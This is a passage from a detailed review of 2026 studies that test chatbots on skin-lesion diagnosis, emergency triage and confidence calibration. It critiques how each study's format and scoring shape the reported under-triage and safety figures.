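The effect of malignancy on diagnostic accuracy depends on the task. In *From ABCD to AI*, Andrei, Nodiți-Cuc and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 to label 100 close-up photographs as benign or malignant. The models correctly labeled 82% to 94% of the 50 benign lesions, but only 48% to 52% of the 50 malignant ones. All three labeled the same 20 cancers benign.

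Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, found the reverse when they asked for the three most likely diagnoses. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 656 photographs from the collection that IMCBench also uses. Gemini's list included the biopsy diagnosis for 68% of the malignant lesions and, by subtraction from the published totals, about 48% of the benign ones. ChatGPT's figures were 50% and 44%. A model that tends to answer "benign" will do badly on cancers when it can give only one label, but a list of three can include both a cancer and a benign condition.

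The uncertainty score was also steady. In the appendix to IMCBench, no model's average score differed by more than 0.06 points between benign and malignant lesions. The main text also reports that uncertainty scores changed by only 0.01 points on average when the researchers removed the patients' medical records, but that comparison tests the effect of missing information rather than severity.

That comparison is the closest IMCBench comes to showing that hedging suits dangerous and harmless lesions equally well, but the evidence is weak. The clinicians did not score uncertainty, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed with the jury. The two models on the jury also ranked first and second on this scale, as they did on accuracy, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out bias towards the jury's own replies.

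The assistants could also have scored the same in both groups by expressing the same doubt to everyone. All of them had instructions to avoid definite diagnoses, and the jury judged whether their confidence suited a remote consultation, which has the same limits for a cyst as for a cancer. The score also does not measure calibration.

The models did hedge more when they had less information. In a separate test of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the average uncertainty score was 3.49 when the photograph was good and the patient described the lesion well, and about 3.80 when either was poor. Accuracy fell from 3.29 to about 2.6. The researchers consider the extra hedging appropriate, though possibly formulaic.

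### How constant advice can lower the safety score

The jury penalised under-triage of malignant lesions, but penalised over-triage of benign ones only if the reply was alarmist. A firm referral could therefore score well for either kind of lesion, while a conditional referral could score well only for a benign one.

Suppose the chatbots gave exactly the same mix of advice to both groups of patients:

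| Advice | Share of patients in each group | Score if benign | Score if malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm referral with a suitable timeframe | 29% | 4 or more | No change |
| Conditional referral | 25% | 4 | 3 |
| Vague or incomplete guidance | 32% | Between 2 and 4 | No change |
| Guidance that could leave a patient without needed care | 14% | 2 or less | No change |

In this example, 54% of benign and 29% of malignant conversations would score 4 or more, and 14% of each would score 2 or less, almost exactly matching the published figures. A quarter of the patients lose one point if their lesion is malignant, so the average falls by 0.25, close to the reported 0.27. The example shows that the chatbots could have produced these results without treating the two groups differently. It doesn't prove that their advice was constant, because the example works backwards from the results.

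The chatbots may even have given better advice about cancers. If 20% of patients with benign lesions and 29% of those with malignant ones received firm referrals, and another 34% of the benign group received conditional referrals that scored 4, the shares scoring 4 or more would again be 54% and 29%. The advice would then have been more urgent for malignant lesions, but still not urgent enough.

Xenochristou and colleagues conclude that models fail to escalate urgency where patients most need it, which fits all of these explanations. They also say that safety "degrades" for malignant conditions. That wording is easier to misread, because the safety score can fall while the advice stays the same. A count of firm and conditional referrals in each group would help show whether the advice changes, but the paper doesn't include one.

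Bhagwat and colleagues' results make it more plausible that chatbots give constant advice for benign and malignant lesions, because the models they tested could barely tell the two apart in photographs. ChatGPT listed at least one cancer among its three diagnoses for 67.3% of malignant lesions and 57.5% of benign ones, and Gemini did so for 81.3% and 77.1%. If chatbots list cancer about as often for both kinds of lesion, their advice is unlikely to vary much. However, these models were given only a photograph, while those in IMCBench could also question the patient.

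IMCBench contains mixed evidence on whether photographs affected the models' advice. In the test with poor photographs and poor descriptions, accuracy dropped but average safety stayed between 3.22 and 3.26, so the quality of the referrals did not depend on how well the models could describe the lesion. In another test, removing the photograph lowered safety by an average of 0.18 points across four models, and by 0.29 for Claude Opus, so photographs did influence some of the advice. Neither test shows whether a photograph of a cancer led to firmer referrals than a photograph of a cyst.

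The jury could check this more directly by rescoring the existing conversations, reading each transcript without the photograph or diagnosis and judging its safety as if the lesion were malignant. Equal averages for the two groups would mean that the advice was equally firm. A lower average for the benign group would mean that the chatbots had referred patients with cancer more firmly, while a higher one would mean that they really had given those patients worse advice.

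If the advice is constant, the models may not need to get better at recognising cancer to become safer. Of the 656 lesions in the full collection, 171 (26%) were malignant, including 29% of those for which ChatGPT listed a cancer and 21% of those for which it listed none. Both figures are far above the 3% risk at which NICE generally recommends an urgent referral, so a chatbot should have recommended an examination for lesions like these whether or not it listed a cancer. This doesn't apply to every spot a patient might photograph, because doctors had already considered all of these lesions suspicious enough to biopsy.

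On this reading, many of the conditional referrals for benign lesions were also too weak. They scored well only because the biopsy, whose result was not available to the chatbot, found nothing dangerous.

A chatbot could close the safety gap by firmly referring everyone. Xenochristou and colleagues suspect that some models with poor visual skills already benefit from frequent referrals. The two Llama models had the lowest accuracy scores, about 2.5, but their safety scores were slightly above average. An evaluator who saw only the safety scores could mistake indiscriminate caution for good judgement. The score would have to penalise needless referrals as well as missed cancers to distinguish the two.

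### Dangerous errors when severity does not vary

Accuracy and safety can also diverge when the cases stay the same. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. Their framework, SaFE-Scale, varies the information a model receives with each question, such as search results or an expert's notes. Because the diseases don't change, severity cannot explain any difference between conditions.

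A radiologist labelled an answer option high-risk if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement, so the label reflects the possible consequences of a mistake rather than the severity of the disease. One question describes a newborn with an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal blood vessel. The correct answer is scimitar syndrome, a malformation of the lung and its veins. Two of the wrong answers are high-risk because they would lead doctors towards different treatment. The third is not, because it is a closely related condition that would not change the child's care.

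To measure confidence, the researchers put each question to most models 20 times and calculated how much the answers varied:

$$P = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{a} p_a \ln p_a}{\ln(K+1)}$$

$p_a$ is the share of replies that chose answer $a$, and $K$ is the number of options. The formula uses $K+1$ to allow for replies that contain no valid answer. Confidence is 1 if all 20 replies agree. For a question with four options, it is 0.88 if 19 agree and 0.57 if the replies split evenly between two answers. Confidence here measures consistency, and the scale gives fairly high scores even when replies disagree, so a score of 0.88 doesn't mean that the model is 88% likely to be right.

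Dangerous overconfidence is the share of questions on which a model's most frequent answer is wrong, is labeled high-risk or "unsafe" (a stricter label), and has a confidence of at least 0.80. With four options and 20 replies, confidence reaches 0.80 only if at least 19 replies agree.

| Information supplied with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
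| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Simple retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as fits | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Expert explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Expert explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

In agentic retrieval, a program broke each question into parts, searched the reference site Radiopaedia and wrote a report for the models to read. This raised accuracy by 4.6 points but left dangerous overconfidence at 8.0%. That rate fell in 14 models and rose in 18. Simple retrieval, which supplied passages from the same site without the extra steps, was less accurate but produced fewer confident, dangerous errors.

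One reason may be that all 34 models read the same report on each question, so a misleading report could lead them all to the same mistake. On one chest question, 28 models made a high-risk error without help, 6 with simple retrieval, and all 34 with agentic retrieval. On a head and neck question, the report reduced the number from 21 to none. Such changes can leave the total number of confident, dangerous errors unchanged even as average accuracy rises.

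The expert explanations produced by far the largest improvement, but their author knew the right answers. These explanations show how safe the models might be with ideal information, which no retrieval system in the study came close to providing.

Confidence was only a weak warning sign of dangerous mistakes. Without extra information, it averaged 94.9% for right answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. With agentic retrieval, the figures were 96.8% and 93.0%, so the gap almost halved. We can't tell from averages how many errors a confidence cutoff would catch, and an AUROC would be a better test of discrimination, but a gap of about four points leaves little room for a cutoff that separates right answers from high-risk errors.

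The models were also no less consistent when a mistake was dangerous than when it was harmless. Without extra information, confidence averaged 86.8% across all wrong answers and was a point higher for high-risk errors. With agentic retrieval, it averaged 90.6% across all wrong answers and was more than two points higher for high-risk errors. Andrei and colleagues saw a similar problem in Gemini 3, whose stated confidence averaged 84.6% when it called a cancer benign and 86.4% when it was right about a lesion.

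The pattern in IMCBench, steady accuracy with lower safety, does not by itself show that a model handles serious disease badly. Wind and colleagues found that accuracy and safety diverged in radiology without any change in severity, and in IMCBench the two scores had a correlation of only 0.23 across all conversations, benign and malignant.

The rates of dangerous error also depend on who applies the labels. A second radiologist, who had not seen the original labels, labeled 69% of the answer options high-risk, compared with 33% for the first. The two agreed on 59.8% of the options, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.29. They mostly differed over borderline options, since the second radiologist confirmed 269 of the first's 289 high-risk labels. Under the second radiologist's labels, many more of the models' mistakes would have counted as dangerous.

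## Urgency advice from mild cases to emergencies

The skin-lesion scores could not show whether chatbots gave firmer advice about cancers, because identical advice could score differently for benign and malignant lesions. Triage tests can show whether advice becomes more urgent when it should, because they compare the level of care a chatbot recommends with the level physicians consider right. In tests published in 2026, the advice generally became more urgent when it should have, but for some emergencies chatbots recommended care one level too low. How often this happened depended heavily on whether the chatbot had to pick from a list or could answer in its own words. These tests mostly compare levels of acuity rather than severity.

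### ChatGPT Health at four levels of urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, on 7 January 2026. By 11 January, Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested it on 60 vignettes, each in 16 variants, and collected 960 responses. Three physicians set the right level of care for each vignette, with high agreement (a kappa of 0.90). Half of the vignettes had one right level, and the rest had two adjacent levels that were both acceptable. The main results cover the 480 responses to the vignettes with one right level.

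| Right level of care | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged | Correct with test results | Correct with symptoms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 35.2% | – | 64.8% | 65.6% | 4.7% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% | 86.2% | 67.5% |
| Emergency department now | 48.4% | 51.6% | – | 43.8% | 53.1% |

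ChatGPT Health triaged non-urgent cases correctly in 35% of responses and emergencies correctly in 48%. It over-triaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 responses (65%) and under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 (52%). The abstract gives the 35% and 48% figures immediately after mentioning "the most dangerous failures", so readers can easily mistake them for failure rates.

Even the wrong advice was more urgent for emergencies than for mild illness. ChatGPT Health told most over-triaged patients to make an ordinary appointment and sent none to an emergency department. It told all 33 under-triaged patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

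Missing information explains much of the over-triage. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of non-urgent cases when it had only symptoms and history, but 34% when it also had test results. For the 24-year-old with a sore throat, it recommended seeing a doctor in 13 of 16 responses when it didn't have the negative strep test result, and in none when it did. A cautious doctor might also have wanted the test.

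Test results did not improve ChatGPT Health's advice in the emergencies. The four emergency vignettes describe two illnesses, each with and without test results. One is diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The other is an asthma attack in a 36-year-old man who is still wheezing after four doses from a rescue inhaler. The asthma case accounts for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses. In the version with test results, his blood carbon dioxide is slightly high, which can mean that a patient is tiring. ChatGPT Health correctly explained this warning sign but treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

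Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health did not under-triage in any of the 128 responses. Adding these to the original emergencies would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). ChatGPT Health would then be more accurate on emergencies than on cases that can wait 24 to 48 hours, so the researchers' conclusion that it fails at both extremes depends on which emergencies they count. In the article's *Peer Review File* (2026), a referee remarks that the extra cases make the chatbot look better on emergencies than the paper first suggested.

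The emergency figure also leaves out 384 responses to vignettes for which the physicians accepted either seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or going to an emergency department. These vignettes included suspected appendicitis and internal bleeding. ChatGPT Health stayed within the acceptable range in 99.5% of responses, but it chose the less urgent option in 73%. A stricter panel could have counted many of those as under-triage.

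The service also has a banner that directs people to a suicide crisis line, but it did not appear more often when the danger was greater. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts who had identified a method, and in 23 of 96 responses to those who had not. Ramaswamy and colleagues call this pattern inverted, but all the banners in each group came from a single scenario. There is stronger evidence that the banner is unpredictable. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none when the message also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

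### The missing confidence scores

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to state its confidence from 0 to 100% after choosing a level of care. These scores could have shown whether its confidence was as reliable in emergencies as in milder cases. Neither Ramaswamy and colleagues' article nor its supplementary tables report the scores, although a referee asked in the *Peer Review File* whether confidence was related to triage errors.

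Accuracy varied so much between urgency levels that constant confidence would have been badly miscalibrated. If ChatGPT Health had stated 85% confidence every time, it would have been overconfident by 37 points in emergencies and 50 points in non-urgent cases, and underconfident by 8 points in cases that could wait weeks. The researchers have published all the responses, so others could calculate the actual gaps between confidence and accuracy. But the emergency figure would still be based on two illnesses, and the prompt did not specify whether "confidence" referred to the diagnosis or the level of care.

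### The dispute over the 52%

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a British publication for general practitioners, that the company welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The spokesperson also said OpenAI continually updates the model.

The test did differ from an ordinary conversation. Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. A referee raised a similar objection before publication. The researchers replied in the *Peer Review File* that they needed standard wording to isolate the effects of race, gender and other details. They also argued that real messages are often less complete, so the test may have underestimated the errors in ordinary use.

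Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the effect of the format directly. They gave the original 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using only the variant without reassurance from friends or obstacles to care. They also had the vignettes rewritten as patients might phrase them, and the models answered these versions either freely or with a single letter. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also classified each free-text answer by the level of care it recommended. The table shows how often each system sent the four emergencies to an emergency department.

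| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, original format | Six models, original format | Six models, patient wording, free text | Six models, patient wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
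| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| **Under-triage overall** | **52%** | **17%** | **50%** | **21%** |

Two figures in a cell mean the judges disagreed. The 50% in free text is close to the original 52%, but the errors come partly from different cases. ChatGPT Health never under-triaged ketoacidosis when given only symptoms, whereas the six models often did in free text.

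Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage recommended care the same day. The scale has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", so the judges assigned these answers to the lower level. How a scale treats same-day care can decide whether a model looks safe. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on invented cases based on Nigerian primary care. In 77 of 100 emergency cases, the smallest model recommended referral that day instead of immediately. It detected 100% of emergencies if same-day referral counted as safe, but only 23% if only immediate referral did.

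Scoring may not explain the whole difference between formats. The models produced new answers for each format, so a model that picked "emergency department now" may have given firmer advice than it did in free text. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

The effect of format also varies with the model and the case, and free text does not always make advice less urgent. In the same researchers' earlier test, which used an asthma case they wrote themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 in which it had to choose a letter. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. But when the six models received Ramaswamy and colleagues' symptoms-only asthma case in patient wording, none of their free-text answers counted as emergency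 advice.

The 17% figure does not refute the 52% either, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT Health's published answers to the four emergency prompts they gave the other models include one under-triage (25%), but four answers are too few to compare with 17%. Leaving out the other variants could also hide real failures. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the patient with ketoacidosis symptoms to an emergency department in all eight variants without an anchoring remark (such as a friend's reassurance), but in only one of the eight with such a remark.

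The physicians also disagree about the asthma case. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for the patients whom ChatGPT Health under-triaged. The physician who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought the asthma patient might not need an emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also point out that the symptoms-only version of the case was still labeled an emergency after the test results were removed. Because asthma accounts for most of the under-triage, this disagreement matters more than it would in a larger set of emergencies.

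Overall accuracy does not reflect these differences. It stayed between 79% and 84% in every format, while under-triage of the four emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%.

### Advice that depends on the next message

Many of the free-text answers gave a plan instead of a single instruction. Using a keyword search, Fraile Navarro and colleagues estimate that in 60% of 720 answers, the advice to seek more urgent care was conditional on information the model did not have. About 37% included a direct question to the patient, and 9% included a request for a measurement before a decision. Of the 48 answers about the four emergencies, 34 were conditional.

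The ketoacidosis case shows why a model might answer this way. The symptoms-only version describes a thirsty, nauseated 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes but gives no blood sugar reading. The usual advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, seek care that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. One reply set the glucose limit at 250. The fuller version of the case gives a reading of 320 mg/dL, so a patient who followed that advice would have gone to hospital. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore contingencies, so they could still count this advice as under-triage.

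This advice is safer than the conditional referrals in dermatology, which can leave someone with a melanoma waiting two weeks to see whether a patch heals. A glucose test takes minutes, and patients who cannot do one are told to go to hospital. Other conditions for seeking care require waiting. For example, an asthma patient told to go to an emergency department only if chest tightness returns within four hours must notice the change and still be able to get help. An evaluator should therefore record the condition, how soon the patient can check it, and what the patient should do in the meantime.

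A single-turn test ends before the patient can reply, so it cannot show whether the model would send a patient with a glucose reading of 320 to hospital or wrongly reassure one who reported feeling a little better. It also gives no information about patients who never reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every model gets the same facts when it asks for them. Evaluators could then score both the final advice and the first message, which is all some patients will act on.

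### Chosen labels and conversational advice in AcuityBench

AcuityBench has many more emergencies. Linzmayer and colleagues combined 914 cases from five public collections, including patients' Reddit posts, chatbot conversations and Ramaswamy and colleagues' vignettes. They tested 12 models on the 527 cases with one agreed level of care, of which 262 were emergencies. Each model answered every case five times by choosing a level from the four-point scale and five times in conversation. GPT-4.1 then judged how urgent the main recommendation was in each conversational reply.

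When choosing labels, most models made more errors on mild cases than on emergencies. The error rate for cases suited to home monitoring ranged from 13% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini to 84% for Llama 3.3 70B. For emergencies, it ranged from under 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which missed 2 of 262, to 34% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B did very well on cases that needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but only because they chose that level for most patients.

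In conversation, all 12 models over-triaged less and under-triaged more.

| Model | Over-triage, chosen label | Over-triage, conversation | Under-triage, chosen label | Under-triage, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 7.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.1% | 8.0% | 4.2% | 14.0% |
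| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 2.5% | 15.4% | 35.7% |

GPT-5.4 was right in 77.2% of cases both when choosing labels and in conversation, but its errors were much more dangerous in conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from first in accuracy when choosing labels to sixth in conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from eighth to first. These rates combine all levels of acuity. Half of the cases are emergencies, which no model can over-triage, so a typical mix of patients would produce less under-triage and more over-triage.

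When a model's two answers to a case differed, the conversational one was less urgent 91% of the time. This made advice more accurate for mild cases and less accurate for urgent ones. In emergencies, a common failure was to suggest calling the doctor or visiting urgent care first, and to list the reasons for going to an emergency department only later. A patient who stops reading after the first recommendation may miss those reasons and not act in time.

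The judge did not seem to be biased towards less urgent labels. On average, its labels were very slightly more urgent than those of two of the researchers, who labelled 132 conversational answers without seeing the judge's labels. The two researchers agreed with the judge 75% and 84% of the time, and with each other 73% of the time. All three used the same scoring rules, so this comparison does not show how patients would interpret the advice.

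The instructions also differed between the two formats. The labelling prompt defined the four levels and explained when a patient needs an emergency department's resources. In most conversational cases, the model answered the patient's message without being asked about urgency. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from models that could recognise an emergency but were not prompted to consider the level of care. The conversational result is more relevant to patients, because few people will give a chatbot a triage scale.

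Agreed labels can also hide disagreement among physicians. AcuityBench squares the number of levels between two physicians' labels and averages the result over all pairs. If three of five physicians choose an emergency department and two choose care within 24 to 48 hours, six of the ten pairs differ by one level and the average is 0.6. This is below the limit of 0.75, so the case counts as agreed and is labeled an emergency. A model that gives the minority's answer is then scored as under-triaging.

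### When physicians disagree

The other 217 AcuityBench cases exceeded that limit, so they have no single right answer. Linzmayer and colleagues compared the spread of the physicians' labels with that of the labels the models chose, and no model closely matched the physicians. The researchers also pooled up to 15 answers per case from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. More than half of these answers agreed on one urgency level in 91.2% of cases, while physicians' labels were comparably concentrated in only 8.3%.

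Part of this contrast arises because the researchers kept only cases on which the physicians had disagreed, so the physicians' labels were bound to vary widely. The comparison is also between disagreement among different people and variation in repeated answers from only three models. One physician asked five times might be as consistent as one model. The result shows that a model's consistent answers don't mean physicians would agree with it, but it doesn't measure how confident the models were.

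On these ambiguous cases, the models chose labels that were on average about a third of a level more urgent than the physicians'. They may not be as cautious in conversation, where their advice on the agreed cases was less urgent.

When GPT-5.4 saw the physicians' ratings, it could describe the uncertainty well but still give advice that a physician would consider dangerous. An independent emergency physician reviewed its explanations for 20 cases on which the ratings differed widely, and gave them an average of 4.75 out of 5 for identifying what the decision depended on. But the reviewer agreed with GPT-5.4's choice of urgency level in only 10 of the 20. In one case, a person had unequal pupils after a head injury, and both the reviewer and GPT-5.4 recognised that the key question was whether this was new. The reviewer chose an emergency department, while GPT-5.4 chose monitoring at home.

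Seeing conflicting ratings may also make a model's advice less urgent. Linzmayer and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 false, conflicting ratings for 20 emergencies on which the physicians had fully agreed. The model chose an emergency department for only 14. It chose the right level of care for 18 of 20 cases suited to home monitoring. The samples are small, and the researchers did not test the same cases with this prompt without the false ratings, so the results can't show how much of the error the ratings caused.

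### Newer models on respiratory questions

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in these studies, in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. In July 2026, they put 150 patient questions about breathing problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, and physicians judged the free-text answers without knowing which model had written them. A third of the questions were high-risk, meaning that the patient needed an ambulance or an emergency department immediately, so risk in this study means acuity.

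| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, low risk | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| Acceptable answers, moderate risk | 90% | 84% | 76% |
| Acceptable answers, high risk | 78% | 68% | 58% |
| Under-triage, high risk | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| No acceptable triage advice, high risk | 16% | 28% | 38% |

All three models gave fewer acceptable answers as risk rose, but this fall doesn't measure only worse triage. The standard was also stricter for high-risk questions, because an acceptable answer had to mention every essential warning sign, and many low-risk questions may have had none. ChatGPT-5.5 missed at least one essential warning sign in 6 of the 50 high-risk questions.

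The figures for high-risk triage are slightly inconsistent. No one can over-triage a patient who needs the most urgent care, so any answer without acceptable triage advice must either under-triage the patient or give no triage advice. ChatGPT-5.5 had four high-risk answers that counted as neither acceptable nor under-triage, but it gave only two answers without triage advice in the whole first round of 150 questions. The other two models' figures have the same problem. The real under-triage rates could therefore be higher than the published ones, though no higher than the figures in the last row.

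Xiao and colleagues' scale has a separate level for same-day care, which the four-level scale lacks. This distinguishes same-day advice from advice to see a doctor within 24 to 72 hours, though both count as under-triage for a high-risk patient. Severe under-triage, which usually meant advice at least two levels too low, occurred in 2%, 6% and 10% of high-risk answers. The physicians also ignored recommendations that depended on symptoms the patient had not mentioned. Like the other free-text tests, this one scored only the first reply, so the patient could not add information.

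### What holds across formats

Across the studies, chatbots generally recommend more urgent care as acuity rises, and most errors are off by one level. Models can also miss emergencies, although the best one missed very few when choosing labels. Textbook emergencies seem easier to recognise than illnesses that are dangerous because they may get worse, but the evidence comes mainly from ChatGPT Health and only six illnesses.

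The rate of under-triage, the balance between under-triage and over-triage, and the ranking of models all depend on the format. A percentage for "missed emergencies" means little without the cases, the permitted answers and an explanation of how same-day or conditional advice was scored. AcuityBench gives the clearest evidence that free conversation makes advice less urgent, because the shift appeared in all 12 models and hundreds of cases, though the smaller tests show that its size and direction can vary from case to case.

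Asking a model to think about severity and acuity separately might help, but the evidence is mixed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to distinguish how serious a condition was from how urgently the patient needed care, then choose one of four levels. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% with this instruction, up from 86.7% when it answered the same messages with only a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.7% to 66.7%. The longer instruction also asked the model to reason as an experienced clinician, and each model answered each case only once, so the effect of separating severity from acuity remains unclear.

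### Severity at the same level of urgency

Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables allow a small comparison that comes closer to testing the effect of severity itself. The tables report results by specialty, and several specialties have only one scenario with a single correct urgency level, so those scenarios can be compared with others that needed care equally soon.

| Scenario | Right level of care | Correct responses | Errors |
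|---|---|---|---|
| Growing mole, possible melanoma | Within weeks | 31 of 32 | 1 too urgent |
| Mildly raised liver enzymes | Within weeks | 31 of 32 | 1 not urgent enough |
| Mildly underactive thyroid | Within weeks | 32 of 32 | None |
| Low platelet count | Within weeks | 25 of 32 | 7 not urgent enough |
| Back pain, possible spinal infection or cancer | Within 24–48 hours | 31 of 32 | 1 not urgent enough |
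| Bell's palsy, a usually temporary facial weakness | Within 24–48 hours | 10 of 32 | 22 too urgent |

Among the scenarios that could wait weeks, ChatGPT Health did as well on a possible melanoma as on mildly raised liver enzymes, even though melanoma is much more dangerous. Its advice about the mole was appropriate in nearly every response. It also made few errors on possible infection or cancer in the spine. These results suggest that severe disease does not necessarily lead to worse advice when acuity is the same. However, each row describes one patient, and the illnesses differ in more than severity.

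Bell's palsy was the less severe of the two conditions that needed care within 24 to 48 hours, yet ChatGPT Health sent most of these patients to an emergency department. This may be because sudden weakness on one side of the face can also be a sign of stroke. If so, it based its advice on the worst disease the symptoms could indicate rather than the disease the patient had. That can be sensible when a message doesn't rule out a stroke, so evaluators need to consider the severity of the plausible alternatives as well as that of the final diagnosis.

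## Numerical confidence in mild and severe cases

Two studies published in 2026 compare calibration across levels of severity or urgency. Both report problems with the most dangerous cases, but one tested only ten cases and the other had only four patients in its most urgent class. Other experiments have varied related features, such as the strength of the evidence, the answer choices and the medical specialty. They show that a model's confidence can be far less reliable for some questions than others, but they don't show whether severity affects that reliability.

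### Severity in a small diagnostic model

*Aletheia* describes a system that helps clinicians in sub-Saharan Africa make diagnoses without an internet connection. Its developers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 27,000 medical examples, then tested it on one case from each of ten categories. The model's first diagnosis was right in eight of the ten cases, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.275. The developers also graded the severity of conditions as critical, high, moderate or low, and found that calibration was worst for the critical ones.

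This is the most direct evidence on severity, but it is very weak. A perfectly calibrated model that gave ten answers, two in each of the five bins between 50% and 100% confidence, would have an average ECE of about 0.23 by chance alone. With ten cases across four severity levels, each level has only two or three, so a single wrong diagnosis could decide which level looks worst. The comparison between levels uses Brier scores, which depend on accuracy as well as calibration, and the model was less accurate on critical conditions.

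The severity grades may also partly measure acuity, because one of the training tasks, called "severity assessment", consists of judging how urgently a patient needs care and where.

The developers chose not to make the probabilities the system's main message. The screen lists the diagnoses in order, each with a severity label and a bar whose length is proportional to its probability. This avoids showing a misleading percentage, though a long bar can still make a clinician too confident.

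### Confidence by triage class

*Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2026) compared three systems on 657 patients who visited an emergency department in Lille, France, over seven months. Each system read a transcript of the triage nurse's interview, along with details such as age and blood pressure, and predicted the patient's acuity on a French scale from 1 (immediately life-threatening) to 6 (not urgent).

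| System | How it works | Is it a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| URGENTIAPARSE | FlauBERT, a French language model, turns the text into numbers for a decision-tree classifier | Yes, in part |
| EMERGINET | FlauBERT and a second network place patients and triage classes on a shared map | It contains one |
| TRIAGEMASTER | Doc2Vec, an older technique, turns the text into numbers for a small neural network | No |

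The paper calls only URGENTIAPARSE a large language model. FlauBERT is tiny by current standards, and none of the three systems is a chatbot. Their probabilities come from how each system classifies patients, so the results are weak evidence of how much confidence a chatbot would state.

Calibration was best for class 4, uneven for class 3, and poor for the most urgent classes, 1 and 2. Nearly all class 2 predictions had probabilities above 80%, and class 1 predictions were overconfident. But class 1 had only four patients, too few to fill the ten calibration bins. The recordings came from a few volunteer nurses, probably at calmer moments, and covered less than 1% of the department's visits. The recorded patients were slightly less urgent than the rest.

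Even the results for the larger classes are doubtful, because URGENTIAPARSE had memorised its training data. It classified every patient in the training set correctly, but only about half of those in the validation set. The paper reports 90% agreement with senior physicians, which is the score a system would get if it were right about all 526 training patients and half of the 131 validation patients. The reported sensitivity for classes 1 and 2 also covers all 90 patients in those classes, including those used for training. The published figures therefore seem to include training patients, and the calibration results may too.

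*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 135 decisions from 62 cases. The models assigned probabilities to four actions: ask for more information, advise self-care, recommend non-urgent care or recommend urgent care. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.133 for DeepSeek Flash to 0.317 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These scores combine all levels of urgency, but the accuracy figures suggest where calibration might fail. DeepSeek Flash and a specialised model called Jev each recognised 22 of the 26 decisions that called for urgent care, but only 3 of the 37 that called for more information. To stay calibrated, a model's confidence would have to drop from about 85% in the first group to about 8% in the second.

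Asking Jev about missing information separately helped it recognise 36 of the 37 cases that needed clarification, but also led it to request clarification in more than half of the 98 that didn't.

### Conflicting evidence

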